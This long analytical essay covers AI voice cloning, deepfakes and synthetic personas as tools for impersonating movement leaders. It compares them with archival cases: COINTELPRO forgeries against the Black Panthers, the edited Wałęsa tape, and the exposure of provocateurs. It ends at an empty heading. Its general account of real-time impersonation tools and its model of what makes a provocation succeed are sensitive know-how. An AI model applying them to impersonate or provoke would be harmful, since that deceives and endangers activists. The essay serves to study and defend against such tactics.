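# AI impersonation of movement leaders and activists as a tool of provocation

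## What impersonation as provocation means

Impersonation as provocation means posing as someone a protest movement, union or dissident community trusts, in order to push the group towards violence, split it or discredit it. Police forces, employers and political rivals did this long before AI, using paid agents, forged letters and false radio orders. Since about 2023, AI has changed the tools. Software can copy a voice from a few seconds of speech and put one person's face on another during a live video call, and a language model can chat as an invented activist for months. Whether these tools make movements easier to wreck is disputed.

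### Terms

An agent provocateur secretly serves an opponent and urges or helps a group to commit acts that will harm it. The labour organiser A. J. Muste caught one during a strike. As Waging Nonviolence's *How to counter the growing threat of agent provocateurs* (2021) tells the story, Muste discovered that a man was taking money to incite the strikers to violence and exposed him, and the union stayed peaceful and won. An infiltrator joins a group under false pretences, whether or not they provoke anything. The Church Committee, which investigated the US intelligence agencies for the Senate in the 1970s, described FBI informants of this kind in its *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports*: the Bureau recruited them first and then inserted them into a group. (It also "turned" people who already belonged. Those people were informers but not, strictly, infiltrators.)

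In practice the roles overlap. The FBI informant Robert Hardy gave leadership, training and resources to the activists who raided a draft board in Camden, and later said he had "taught them everything they knew". The sociologist Gary Marx describes the case in *External Efforts to Damage or Facilitate Social Movements* (1979).

A forged attribution is a message falsely presented as coming from a particular real person or group. Marx gives the example of fake orders broadcast on the radio frequency that marshals were using to control demonstrations. Snitch-jacketing means planting false evidence that a loyal member is an informer. The FBI did this to William Albertson, who had been a Communist party member for almost thirty years. The forged papers included an offer of information in return for a "raise in expenses", and the party expelled him.

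A deepfake is audio, video or an image in which AI shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. The Strategist's *Tailored psychological warfare* describes one that appeared on Facebook in July 2025, presented as a leaked video call in which exiled Hong Kong activists worried that Britain might extradite them. The European Union's AI Act, quoted in Zolynski's *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations* (2026), defines the word more broadly to include objects, places and events, provided the result "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice, such as the fake recording of London's mayor described in the BBC's *Sadiq Khan says fake AI audio of him nearly led to serious disorder*. A synthetic persona is an invented person whose profile, pictures or conversation AI produces. An example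 would be a student organiser with a generated portrait and a year of generated posts about rent strikes. Many of the accounts that spread the Hong Kong video were cruder, with scenery for profile pictures and no personal details.

A human infiltrator has to earn trust, and Marx points out that this means doing things that help the movement. A synthetic persona has to do much the same. Someone using a voice clone instead relies on trust that a real person spent years building, but that person can deny that the message is theirs.

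### Aims and audiences

Radicalising a movement means getting its members to do something violent or illegal that they would not otherwise have done. Marx describes the classic version, in which authorities covertly encourage a group so that they can punish it later. Dividing a movement means turning its members against one another by feeding jealousies, factions and suspicion. Discrediting a movement means making outsiders think worse of it, which does not require the movement to do anything. For example, the FBI sent a Hollywood columnist an anonymous letter claiming that Jane Fonda had led obscene and violent chants at a Black Panther rally, which Fonda denied.

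One operation can serve several of these aims, since a riot that a provocateur starts will also look bad on the news. But the aims have different requirements. Radicalising fails unless somebody acts, discrediting requires only that outsiders believe the deception, and division may not require anyone to believe a particular lie. For example, an FBI directive recommended more interviews with New Left activists because these would "enhance the paranoia endemic in these circles". The International Center on Nonviolent Conflict (ICNC), which publishes research for activists, says that successful movements tend to have unity, wide participation, strategic planning and nonviolent discipline. ICNC's *How Agent Provocateurs Harm Our Movements* (2021) argues that provocateurs damage all four.

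Fakes with the same aim can have different audiences. A fake may address the public, as the Khan audio did, or a movement's members, like the false notices Marx mentions, which told activists that an event had been moved or cancelled. It may also address one leader in private, though the best-documented AI example of this comes from business. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup joined a live video conference with people who appeared to be the company's chief financial officer and other executives, and then sent them about HK$200 million in 15 transfers. *Expose Your Disguise* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the live conversation to real-time voice conversion.

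The equivalent in a movement would be a late-night call to a strike captain from someone who sounds like the union's president. Journalists can find a public fake and researchers can count its shares, but a private one comes to light only if the victim realizes what happened and is willing to admit it. A list of reported cases will therefore probably undercount private approaches, perhaps badly.

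### Four links in a chain

Whatever the aim and audience, an attempt has to complete a chain. The message must reach its audience. The audience must take it as authentic. It must change what they do or think, and it must do so before a correction arrives. Let $p_1$ be the chance that the message gets through, $p_2$ the chance that people believe it given that it got through, and so on for $p_3$ and $p_4$. The chance that the whole attempt works is then

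$$P = p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4.$$

The links with the lowest chances leave the most room to raise $P$. Suppose, for illustration, that a forged letter would already convince a strike leader half the time, but the message would get into the right private chat only one time in twenty. A flawless voice clone could then at most double $P$, while solving the access problem could raise it as much as twentyfold.

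Making fakes easier to produce can raise the number of attempts without changing $P$. A hundred independent attempts, each with a one in a hundred chance of success, give about a 63% chance of at least one success. But attempts on the same group are not independent, because its members grow suspicious after the first exposed fake and $p_2$ falls. Repeated attempts should therefore work best against many separate groups that don't share information with each other.

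Different evidence bears on each link. Evidence on reach comes from platform companies' disclosures about fake accounts and AI-run personas, and from reported cases in which someone traced who shared the fake. For authenticity, there are experiments on whether people can tell a cloned voice from a real speaker. Tests of detection tools are also relevant, since a reliable tool would help people who cannot tell by ear.

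The longest record on the third link is historical and comes from government archives, including the letters the FBI forged to widen the split in the Black Panther Party, and from research on how violence and infiltration affected movements. That record is mixed. Marx judged the FBI's covert programmes of the 1960s and early 1970s to be consistent with success against the Klan, the Communist party and the more radical Black groups, and least successful against the antiwar, student and moderate civil rights movements.

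Evidence about corrections comes from cases that show how quickly a denial followed, from platforms' rules and the law, and from the ways movements authenticate their leaders' messages. The simplest way to authenticate a message is the second-channel check, which means confirming it with its supposed sender through a different, already trusted route. If a fake order has already led to a broken window and an arrest, proving it was fake comes too late to prevent them. Some people will also doubt a truthful denial if they are used to the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake.

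### What the software does

*Voxtral TTS* (2026) presents a system that clones a voice from a recording. Software compresses the recording into a string of codes, some representing the words and others the sound of the voice. When the user types a new text, the model predicts, step by step, the codes that would result if the same voice read it aloud, and a decoder turns them into sound. The model needs only three seconds of speech and handles nine languages, and anyone can download it. In blind comparisons, native speakers preferred Voxtral's clones to a commercial rival's 68.4% of the time. The test measured which clone sounded better, so it doesn't show whether a longtime colleague would mistake either one for the real person.

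Voice conversion starts with a live speaker rather than typed text. The software separates the impersonator's words from their voice, substitutes the target's vocal characteristics and rebuilds the audio. Zhang and colleagues put the delay in current streaming systems at under a tenth of a second. Because the process preserves the impersonator's rhythm and emotion, they consider it better for live fraud than text-to-speech, which they find too slow and flat. Voxtral's developers designed their text-to-speech system for low-latency streaming, so the difference in speed may not last.

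Face-impersonation software either replaces one person's face with another's or animates a picture of the target. Such fakes used to be either convincing or live, but *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) reports that they can now be both. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that a single image is enough for animation on consumer hardware. A live swap needs one public photo and a consumer graphics card. For *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), six people posed as 24 others in 108 live sessions.

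AI lets an impersonator copy a leader's likeness, work quickly and hold live conversations. ASIS, an association of security professionals, relays a 2026 assessment that many of the tools cost little or nothing, require no technical expertise and let their users stay anonymous. *X-Voice* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a small open model that makes a cloned voice speak any of 30 languages. This probably helps provocation mainly by letting an opponent who doesn't speak the movement's language produce speech in it, since followers would notice if their leader suddenly became fluent in a new language.

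A provocateur also needs things that AI impersonation does not supply. One is knowledge of the group's internal quarrels. Marx called information gathering "a prerequisite for most other activities" against a movement, and a clone of the treasurer's voice is of little use to someone who doesn't know whom the treasurer has fallen out with. The provocateur also needs access to the private chats and phone numbers through which members hear from their leaders. Timing matters too, since a false order that might have no effect in a quiet week could have a large one an hour before a march.

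None of the three is always hard to get. The fear of extradition behind the Hong Kong video was public knowledge, and a language model can search years of open posts for signs of a feud. Access is easier at large demonstrations, which, as Marx noted, bring strangers together without the usual ways of verifying who anyone is. Private channels seem to be the strongest obstacle, but a lost phone can give an outsider access to them.

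### Two rival expectations

One expectation is that cheap AI impersonation will make provocation much more dangerous. The best reason to think so is that an organiser who doubted a letter could once phone its supposed author and recognise the voice. If an impersonator can now hold a conversation in that voice, the impersonation is more convincing than a forged letter and also defeats the usual way of catching one. Anonymous, nearly free tools would also let people attempt provocation who could never have run an infiltrator, and make it worth attacking groups too small for a state to have bothered with.

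The rival view is that the difficulty of faking someone's likeness never limited provocation. Albertson's comrades had known him for years, yet forged papers were enough to turn them against him. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, make the general case from elections. Commentators predicted that generative AI would upend the 2024 elections, and it did not. Their explanation is that the hard part was always reaching people and changing their minds, not making content. They cite a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments that put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections at zero. In another study, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect.

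That argument is strong on $p_1$ and $p_3$ for a mass public, but it applies only partly to provocation. A campaign needs to move the average person, whereas a provocateur may need only three angry people out of three thousand. Simon and Altay also hold that people readily accept surprising news from sources they trust, and an impersonator poses as such a source. But members of a movement know their leaders far better than voters know a candidate, and can often check with them directly.

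If a fake's likeness to the leader matters most, cases of members acting on a fake leader's word should become more common as the tools improve, and good fakes should do noticeably more damage than bad ones. If likeness matters little, crude and polished fakes should do about equally well, and the harm should be concentrated where the impersonator had inside knowledge or access to private channels.

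The Hong Kong video could support either view. It was poorly made, with lips out of step with the words and faces that froze, and it gained little traction. If the workmanship was to blame, a better version should succeed. But The Strategist reports that the video stayed mostly within the pro-Beijing camp, which suggests that it failed before many exiles could judge whether it looked real.

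## Forged letters and doctored tapes in government archives

Governments forged messages from activists long before software could clone a voice, and historians can now read some of the files. Between 1968 and 1971 the FBI attacked the Black Panther Party with forged letters. In 1982 and 1983 Poland's communist government attacked Lech Wałęsa, the leader of the Solidarity trade union, with a tape of his own voice. The letters appear to have done much more damage, even though most of them went to only a few readers and the Polish government eventually played the tape to the whole country on prime-time television.

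### The programme against the Panthers

The letters were part of COINTELPRO, the FBI's secret programme for disrupting domestic political groups. In August 1967 the Bureau extended the programme to what it called "Black Nationalist Hate Groups". The public learned of COINTELPRO after burglars took files from an FBI office in 1971. In 1976 the Church Committee's staff published a study of the Bureau's internal memoranda, *The FBI's Covert Action Program to Destroy the Black Panther Party*.

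One FBI memorandum listed five goals: to prevent a coalition of militant black nationalist groups, to prevent the rise of a "messiah" who could unify them, to prevent violence by them, to discredit the groups and their leaders so that they could not become respectable, and to stop the groups' long-term growth, especially among the young.

The Panthers, a revolutionary party based in Oakland, California, were not among the programme's original targets. In September 1968 the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, called them "the greatest threat to the internal security of the country", and by July 1969 they had become its main focus. FBI headquarters eventually authorised 293 "Black Nationalist" actions, 233 of them against the Panthers.

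### Letters between Oakland and Algiers

In early 1970, Huey Newton was in prison in California and Eldridge Cleaver was living in exile in Algiers. They were the party's two best-known leaders, and that March the FBI set out to permanently divide their followers.

In the first letter, which was anonymous, the FBI told Cleaver that party leaders in California were trying to undercut his influence. Cleaver assumed that Connie Matthews, the party's representative in Scandinavia, had sent it, and he expelled three of the party's international representatives. The FBI did not have to choose whom to impersonate, because Cleaver supplied a plausible author himself.

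The Bureau then adopted the identity he had given it, and headquarters forged a second letter from Matthews to David Hilliard, the party's chief of staff in Oakland. It claimed that Cleaver "has tripped out" and urged Hilliard to do something about it. The FBI's attaché in Paris had orders to hold the letter until Matthews was passing through the city after a trip to Algiers, so that the postmark would match her movements.

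The Panthers tried to verify the letters. In early May Cleaver telephoned party headquarters and spoke to several people, including Matthews herself, and the letters came up. Elbert "Big Man" Howard, who edited the party's newspaper, had apparently carried a copy of the second letter to Algiers, where the Panthers compared it with the first. This was close to a textbook second-channel check, and it partly worked. Some leaders suspected the CIA or the FBI, but others suspected Panthers in Paris, and by the end of May the FBI was hearing that suspicion had settled on party members in Europe.

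The Panthers seem to have worked out that Matthews had not written the letters, but not who had. A wrong guess served the FBI nearly as well as belief in the letters would have, since either way Panthers ended up distrusting other Panthers.

When Newton left prison in August 1970, the Bureau's Philadelphia office had an informant hand out a fake party directive that praised Cleaver and Hilliard and suggested that Newton was useful only as a "drawing card". Headquarters then approved mailing the directive to Newton with a note from an invented party worker who was indignant on his behalf. The Bureau also wrote letters from imaginary supporters. After Newton appealed to homosexuals and other oppressed groups to unite with the party, headquarters approved complaints to Hilliard, forged to look as if they came from sympathisers in poor Black neighbourhoods.

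In December the party held a convention in Washington that left most of the delegates dissatisfied. The FBI's Los Angeles office proposed exploiting the "distance and lack of personal contact between Newton and Cleaver" by sending Cleaver a wave of complaints about Newton's leadership. The FBI then wrote to him as a supposed Columbia University student and several supposed white revolutionaries. It sent one of these letters, from "Lawrence Thomas" of Students for a Democratic Society, through the Oakland headquarters to find out whether Newton's people would pass the criticism on.

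In January 1971 the FBI again impersonated Matthews, who was now Newton's personal secretary. The new letter told Cleaver that headquarters was "dreadfully disorganized" and that they must get rid of either Newton or the disloyal members. According to an FBI memorandum, this letter "undoubtedly provoked" Cleaver into telephoning Newton. The FBI overheard the call through its wiretaps on Newton's phones and party headquarters, and used what it heard in its next letter, which it signed with Howard's name. That letter mentioned that Newton had spoken to Cleaver on Friday and complained that Newton was lying to Cleaver about a fancy apartment. It added, "I can't risk a call as it would mean certain expulsion."

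That sentence gave Cleaver a reason not to expect the real Howard on the phone. The rest of the letter shows how a forgery prompted a conversation, which gave the FBI the details that made the next forgery convincing.

The same wiretaps provided information for a letter to Newton's brother, Melvin, warning of a murder plot by Cleaver's followers and the New York chapter. Melvin thought the letter was so specific that somebody "on the inside" must have written it. Newton became convinced that there was an informer at headquarters. His inference was reasonable, but the inside information in this letter, at least, came from the wiretaps.

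On 2 February FBI headquarters gave 29 field offices eight days to propose ways of disrupting their local Panther chapters and setting them against the national leadership. Later that month Cleaver went on television, where he criticised recent expulsions and suggested removing Hilliard. Newton then expelled Cleaver and the party's whole section in Algiers. On 25 March the FBI's San Francisco office sent the party's support committees in Europe a letter under Hilliard's name, on copied party letterhead. It announced the expulsion and threatened anyone who helped Cleaver.

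Headquarters declared success the same day. It told two of its offices that the differences between Newton and Cleaver "now appear to be irreconcilable" and that it was time for new targets. It proposed Hilliard, Howard and Bobby Rush of the Chicago chapter. Howard and Rush had recently had to affirm their loyalty to Newton in the party newspaper, so headquarters reasoned that they must already be under some suspicion.

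The best evidence that the FBI's letters contributed to the split is that the first one led Cleaver to expel three people and the January letter from "Matthews" led him to telephone Newton. Kathleen Cleaver, Eldridge's wife, testified in 1976, "We did not know who to believe about what", though she attributed the uncertainty to the whole situation and not only to the letters.

But Newton really was expelling people, and Cleaver's complaint on television was about those expulsions. The FBI also chose this quarrel because it looked promising, so a breach might have come anyway. The letters probably sped it up and made it more bitter, but the files do not establish whether the two men would have stayed together without them.

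### Forgeries meant to start fights

Other forgeries were meant to provoke violence. In southern California, the Panthers had a violent rivalry with the US organization, a Black nationalist group led by Ron Karenga (the name doesn't refer to the country). In January 1969 members of Karenga's group killed two Panthers at the University of California, Los Angeles. A month later the FBI's San Diego office asked for permission to mail the Panthers insulting cartoons that appeared to come from Karenga's group. The first went out in early March, and the Panthers who saw it took it for an attack by their rivals.

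The two groups then began to talk. On 27 March the San Diego office learned that the local Panther leader had promised not to hold a grudge over the killings, and the same day it asked permission to send three more cartoons. It mailed them about a week later, knowing the two sides were meeting. On 4 April the groups clashed in a San Diego park. The agent in charge credited the cartoons, citing an informant who said they were "really shaking up" the party. Members of Karenga's group killed another Panther in May and one more in August. The San Diego office told headquarters that it was working out how to capitalise on the situation, and it considered a new cartoon to keep the rift going.

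The March request is damning evidence of intent, because the office asked for more provocation just as it learned of a truce. It is weaker evidence that the provocation had an effect, because members of Karenga's group had already killed two Panthers before the first cartoon arrived. The San Diego office claimed that its programme was behind a substantial amount of the unrest, but admitted that it could not attribute the unrest to any specific action.

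The committee's staff established "beyond doubt" that senior FBI officials wanted violent confrontations and approved tactics meant to produce them. Because the Panthers often moved in violent surroundings, the staff could not directly link any particular act of violence to a particular FBI effort to promote it. James Adams, an FBI official, had testified that none of the programmes "contemplated violence", but the staff cited a May 1970 memorandum in which the Los Angeles office regretted that the local Panthers were too afraid of Karenga's group to be drawn into a fight. The office planned to tell Karenga's group when and where the Panthers would meet, and so "grant nature the opportunity to take her due course".

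In Chicago, the FBI tried to set the Blackstone Rangers, a large and heavily armed street gang, against the Panthers. The two groups were discussing a merger in December 1968. The Chicago office drafted a letter to the Rangers' leader, Jeff Fort, from "a black brother you don't know", warning him that the Panthers blamed him for getting in their way and that "there's supposed to be a hit out for you". The office hoped Fort would retaliate against the Panthers' leaders. It had considered sending the Panthers a similar letter about a Ranger plot, but decided against it because it thought the Panthers were less prone to violence.

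Hoover approved the letter to Fort on 30 January 1969. By then the merger was already failing. A meeting in late December had broken up in an argument, each side had given the other a one-day ultimatum to join it, and on 16 January the Panther leader Fred Hampton had said publicly that Fort was threatening to blow his head off. The staff found no evidence linking the letter to later clashes, and the dates suggest that the two groups were already on bad terms when Hoover approved it.

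A human provocateur may have done more. Rush told the staff that before a shooting in April 1969, the FBI informant William O'Neal had told armed Panthers that Rangers had shot a fellow Panther, and insisted that they retaliate. The staff could not confirm this account.

Headquarters also rejected some forgeries, though rarely on moral grounds. In August 1970 the Los Angeles office proposed sending Hilliard a letter from a supposed hired killer, warning him not to get in the way when the killer came for Newton. Headquarters refused because the threat might break extortion law and later embarrass the Bureau. The FBI dropped another plan, to expel "fringe" Panthers with forged letters from a party official, because it had run out of stationery, according to a one-page document released by MuckRock, a news site that publishes records obtained through freedom of information requests.

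This detail suggests the forgers thought members would obey an expulsion letter only if it came on the right paper. Faking the paper now takes almost no effort, since anybody with a scanner can copy a letterhead.

### Strangers on the telephone

FBI agents also used the telephone, and these calls are the nearest thing in the files to a fake voice message, although the agents did not imitate anyone the listener knew. In May 1969, shortly before Bobby Seale, a national Panther leader, was due to speak in Oregon, an agent posing as a friend from Oregon called Seale's mother and warned that it might be dangerous for her son to come. A recent bombing in Eugene, Oregon, made the warning easier to believe. She told party headquarters, and Seale stayed at home and also cancelled a trip to Seattle. The San Francisco office calculated that he had lost more than $1,700 in speaking fees.

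An earlier caller told the mother of Stokely Carmichael, another prominent activist, that Panthers were out to kill her son. The New York office noted that he left for Africa the next day. In San Diego, anonymous callers told Panther leaders that certain members were police agents. Informants inside the party spread matching rumours, and a group of Panthers accused three members. One of them fled the city in fear for his life, according to the FBI.

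All these outcomes come from FBI offices reporting on their own work, and Carmichael may have already planned his journey. Still, the evidence in the Seale case is fairly strong, because the Bureau could trace the warning as it passed from his mother to headquarters and then to him. An unfamiliar voice was enough to keep him at home, since he would give up only a few lectures by staying and might be killed if he ignored a true warning.

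### The Wałęsa tape

The Polish government had a much better recording to work with. It had imposed martial law in December 1981 and interned Wałęsa, whose union had recently had ten million members. On 29 September 1982 his brother Stanisław visited him at Arłamów, in the far south-east of the country. According to Majchrzak's *„Rozmowa braci”* ("The brothers' conversation", 2022), the visit's real purpose was to record a short interview for the Western media, with Wałęsa's 39th birthday as the pretext. The brothers drank and argued, and the security service recorded them.

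Friszke (2016), in *Lech Wałęsa w sieci bezpieki* ("Lech Wałęsa in the security service's net"), traces what happened to the tape. Wałęsa's guards, listening through a hidden microphone, realised that Stanisław had recorded part of the conversation on his own small recorder. The next day an officer who was supposed to take Stanisław to the railway station drove him to a police station instead and seized the recorder. An interior ministry unit then edited the tapes, probably using recordings from both the bug and the seized machine.

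The surviving transcript covers about 25 minutes of fragments. Wałęsa swears constantly, says his family descends from a Roman emperor, complains that the Church wants to put a knife in his back, and discusses what to do with more than a million dollars in prize money, perhaps through the Vatican's bank.

The ministry first used the material on the Church. In November 1982 it showed a record of the conversation to Father Alojzy Orszulik, who visited Wałęsa on behalf of the bishops, and then sent it to the Vatican. In May 1983 a police laboratory examined the tape. Its experts compared the speakers' vocabulary, grammar, rhythm and pitch with other recordings and identified both brothers. They also concluded that someone had caused the gaps by stopping the recorder, and they found no trace of editing in the fragments.

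In *Stenogram tak zwanej rozmowy braci i jej ekspertyza*, Skórzyński and Majchrzak publish the experts' opinion and point out that the experts never asked why anyone would stop a recorder sixteen times in one conversation, sometimes after a single sentence. An obvious possible answer is that somebody chose the passages and copied them one by one. In that case, every word could be genuine and the recording still misleading, and a laboratory looking for splices and erasures might well find none.

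Polish state television broadcast a film called *Pieniądze* ("Money") in prime time on 27 September 1983. University Daily Kansan's *Polish officials charge that Walesa stashed $1 million* (1983), a UPI report, describes a half-hour documentary built around a scratchy tape full of obscenities. According to the authorities, Lech Wałęsa's brother Stanisław had made the recording with Lech's consent, reports *Reżym oskarża Lecha Wałęsę* (1983) in Dziennik Związkowy, Chicago's Polish-language daily. Wałęsa said the tapes were fabricated.

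Friszke writes that bishops and ordinary citizens alike took the film for a forgery by the regime, and that Wałęsa's position did not suffer. When the interior minister, General Czesław Kiszczak, had raised the matter of the dollars with him ten months earlier, Wałęsa had answered that the nation would believe him and not the authorities.

The evidence supports only part of his denial. Historians accept that the conversation took place and that the ministry edited the tape. The episode looks like an early case of the liar's dividend, though an odd one, because the people who dismissed the tape were right that the secret police had tampered with it.

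### Why the letters worked better

The FBI forged letters using some knowledge of the party's affairs, but it had no recordings of Newton insulting Cleaver. The Polish ministry had its target's real voice saying embarrassing things. If likeness to the real person determined whether these campaigns worked, the Polish one should have been more successful.

Probably the most important difference was that the FBI's letters claimed to come from comrades, while the Polish film came openly from the government that had locked Wałęsa up, on a channel with a poor reputation. In the first weeks of martial law, police headquarters around the country supplied most of the regional reports for the television news, according to *Made in MSW* (Majchrzak, 2021). A photograph from Gdańsk in 1981 shows the slogan "the TV news lies" painted on the pavement.

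Viewers had also heard the story before, and by the time the film appeared, Poles had been disbelieving this sort of material for almost a year. In November 1982 a Politburo member had suggested in print that Wałęsa could put his "fortune" of about a million dollars in the Vatican bank and live off the interest. A newspaper that claimed to be a regional Solidarity organ printed a cartoon of him in riot police uniform, chasing the union's underground leaders with a truncheon. Sympathisers thought the paper was a forgery, according to NZPA's *Walesa target of mysterious muck-raking*, and passengers on a Warsaw bus tore up a similar caricature.

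To discredit Wałęsa, the government also had to change the minds of a large part of the population, whereas the FBI only needed two men, who rarely met and already had reasons to distrust each other, to think a little worse of each other. A few expulsions then completed the split between them.

Differences between the two countries could explain some of this, so it helps that the Polish service also tried something closer to the FBI's method. In early 1982 it took a copy of a report and two receipts for money from the file of an informer code-named "Bolek". It added a leaflet by a fictitious "Mieszko II", who claimed to have unmasked Wałęsa as Bolek and accused him of helping to prepare martial law. (Wałęsa has denied being an informer. Since some of the papers came from a real file, this was not straightforward snitch-jacketing.)

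In February the service planted the packet on Anna Walentynowicz, a Solidarity activist whom it had interned. She had been fighting with Wałęsa throughout 1981, and Friszke judges the operation effective to the extent that it confirmed her suspicions. In April officers planted an identical packet in the flat of Marek Mądrzejewski, an underground activist in Bydgoszcz, while they were searching it. He was not fooled, and told his interrogators that someone had planted strange documents on him. The two cases differed in the reader and in whether the way the papers arrived gave away who had brought them.

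These cases fit the view that the quality of a fake matters less than inside knowledge and private access. But the "Howard" letter is a reason for caution, because the real Howard could be reached by phone and the forgers, unable to produce his voice, had to invent an excuse for his silence. The archives show that provocation can succeed without a good likeness, but they don't show how much a cloned voice would have added.

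### What the files can prove

Internal files are most useful as evidence of intent and method. An FBI office usually had to explain a forgery's purpose to headquarters before sending it, and that explanation survives alongside the text of the letter. The files on the letter to Jeff Fort, for example, record what it was meant to achieve.

The archives are much less reliable on results. The offices that ran the operations also reported on them to superiors who had asked for successes. In San Diego, for example, agents got permission to phone a bishop's office posing as angry parishioners and complain about Father Frank Curran, who let the Panthers serve free breakfasts to children in his church. A month later the office reported that the diocese had transferred the priest to New Mexico and that he was now "completely neutralized". The calls may have caused the transfer, but the memorandum shows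 only that it came after them. Offices also had little reason to write at length about letters that the recipients threw away.

Some operations may have left no record. A Panther leader told the committee's staff that an FBI agent had tried to break up his marriage by showing his wife photographs supposedly of him with other women. The Bureau's documents contain nothing about the visit, and it is impossible to tell from the files alone whether nobody wrote it down or it did not happen as he described.

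Poland's communist interior ministry tried to forge papers about Wałęsa's supposed work as an informer, to keep him from winning the Nobel Peace Prize. The Institute of National Remembrance (IPN), which prosecutes communist-era crimes, closed its investigation in 2015. According to IPN's *Zakończenie śledztwa w sprawie zbrodni komunistycznych*, the ministry's own handwriting experts rejected every forgery, and officers then destroyed all of the material. Friszke, drawing on a ministry officer's statement from 1985, writes instead that letters about Wałęsa's alleged reports did reach members of the prize jury and prevented him from winning in 1982. The two accounts may concern partly different papers. But the officer's statement is weak evidence of why the committee in Oslo chose someone else, and Friszke's claim needs evidence from the committee's side.

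The authorship of such material can remain uncertain. The FBI sent copies of a violent *Black Panther Coloring Book* to businesses that supported the Panthers' breakfast program, and many people have since taken the book for an FBI forgery. A former member of the party's steering committee testified that Seale had ordered it destroyed because it misrepresented the party's ideology. Another former Panther, Akinsanya Kambon, has claimed that the book is genuine, MuckRock notes. If he is right, the FBI didn't need to forge anything, because it could mail a book the party had disowned to the people most likely to be shocked by it.

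## How infiltrators and provocateurs were exposed

The Panthers who compared the forged letters in Algiers suspected the FBI but could not prove it. Proof of who was behind a provocation has usually come from outside the movement, from an official who talked or a stolen file, and often years later. Occasionally activists found it themselves. The differences matter for AI impersonation because several of these ways of finding proof require a person to catch.

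### A police chief confirms a suspicion

Yevno Azef spied for the Russian police from 1893. By 1904 he was also running the assassination squad of the Socialist Revolutionary Party, which killed the interior minister, Vyacheslav von Plehve, that July and Grand Duke Sergei the following February. Azef helped organise both murders while betraying other comrades to the police. He doesn't quite fit the definition of an agent provocateur, since the police who paid him would hardly have wanted their own minister killed, and he may have been acting mainly in his own interest.

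In 1905 an anonymous letter, apparently from inside the police, warned the party that Azef and another member, Nikolai Tatarov, were traitors. Both accusations were true. Party members killed Tatarov but cleared Azef, whose successful assassinations looked like proof of loyalty.

Vladimir Burtsev, a revolutionary historian who specialised in unmasking informers, learned from a former secret police official that an agent code-named "Raskin" was high in the party, and worked out that Raskin must be Azef. The party's leaders did not believe him and brought him before a court of honour in Paris. But Burtsev had already taken his evidence to Alexei Lopukhin, the head of Russia's Police Department until 1905. In September 1908 he had joined Lopukhin on a train in Germany and spent hours laying it out. Lopukhin eventually said that he knew nobody called Raskin but had met an engineer named Azef.

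Azef then visited Lopukhin in St Petersburg to beg him to keep quiet, which worsened his own position. In December Lopukhin repeated his account to party delegates in London. Azef offered a stay in Berlin as an alibi, but the party checked it and found it false. He fled in January 1909.

Lopukhin had been in charge of the agents, so his confirmation that Azef was an informer settled the question, which Burtsev's reasoning alone had not done. It came some fifteen years after Azef started informing, too late to help the comrades he had betrayed. The news also had roughly the effect a provocateur would have wanted, because it demoralised the party and made its members suspicious of one another.

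Some informants change sides much sooner. Robert Hardy, who had trained the Camden draft-board raiders for the FBI, gave the defence a sworn statement within a year of the August 1971 raid and later testified for it. The jury acquitted the defendants in 1973.

### Burglars, a reporter and the Senate

On 8 March 1971, a group calling itself the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI stole more than 1,000 documents from the Bureau's office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed them to newspapers. The attorney general, John Mitchell, asked editors not to publish them, which more or less confirmed that they were genuine. The Bureau never caught the burglars, according to HeinOnline's *COINTELPRO*, and members of the group did not identify themselves until 2014.

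The stolen papers described widespread spying but contained little about the forged letters. One sheet carried the unexplained word "COINTELPRO". Carl Stern, an NBC television reporter, asked the government what the word meant, got no answer, and sued under the Freedom of Information Act. He won in 1973 and received the first documents describing the programme that December.

The Senate then set up the Church Committee, whose *Volume 6* covers seven days of hearings on the FBI in November and December 1975. Witnesses included current and former FBI directors and an informant from the Ku Klux Klan. The final report followed in 1976, five years after the burglary and twenty after the programme began.

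The burglars found the name COINTELPRO but didn't learn what it referred to. Stern obtained documents, but he had no power to question the people who wrote them. The Senate could question them, but in early 1971 it would probably not have known what to ask for.

The FBI had officially stopped by then. Headquarters closed the programmes at the end of April 1971, seven weeks after the burglary, to protect their secrecy, although Senate investigators later found that a few similar operations took place after that date. The fear of exposure therefore had an effect much sooner than exposure itself, but still too late to help the Panthers. Newton had already expelled Cleaver before the burglary, and the FBI still sent the forged Hilliard letter to Europe seventeen days after it.

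### Boots at Montebello

The fastest exposure took three days, beginning on 20 August 2007, when protesters gathered outside a meeting of the leaders of Canada, the United States and Mexico at Montebello, Quebec. Dave Coles, president of a Canadian paper and communications workers' union, was trying to keep the front of the crowd peaceful when three large men with bandanas over their faces moved in, one of them holding a rock. Coles told the man to put it down and accused all three of being police.

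People filmed the argument. The men pushed through the police line, where officers put them on the ground and handcuffed them. The video spread on YouTube, and viewers noticed in photographs that the soles of the men's boots had the same markings as the arresting officers' boots. The provincial police, the Sûreté du Québec, at first denied that the men were police officers, then admitted it on 23 August.

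In this case, Coles accused the man before he had thrown anything. It is less clear what the three men were there to do. The police said that they were looking for violent protesters and that somebody in the crowd had given the officer the rock. The matching boots were good evidence that the men worked for the police, but they didn't show what the men had been told to do. In that respect, the Montebello video was weaker evidence than an ordinary FBI memorandum.

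### Testimony in exchange for amnesty

In June 1985 Joe Mamasela, who worked for the security police, posed as a guerrilla from the armed wing of the African National Congress and gave hand grenades to young activists in the townships east of Johannesburg. The police had tampered with the grenades so that they would explode at once. When the activists tried to use them, at least seven died and others lost limbs or were severely injured.

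At a funeral in Duduza township that July, a crowd looking for a culprit accused a young woman, Maki Skosana, of having helped the stranger, and burned her to death in front of television cameras. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission later heard that she had not been involved.

The commission, which began work after apartheid ended, could grant amnesty for political crimes, but only to people who disclosed what they had done. In 1996 Johan van der Merwe, a former national police commissioner, acknowledged his part in the grenade operation and said the minister responsible for the police had approved it.

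That was eleven years after the deaths. Van der Merwe had every reason to keep quiet under the old government, but the new one could prosecute him if he did not confess. Such testimony can show who gave the orders better than any video, but a movement cannot count on getting it, because that may require its opponents to lose power.

### A birth certificate and a passport

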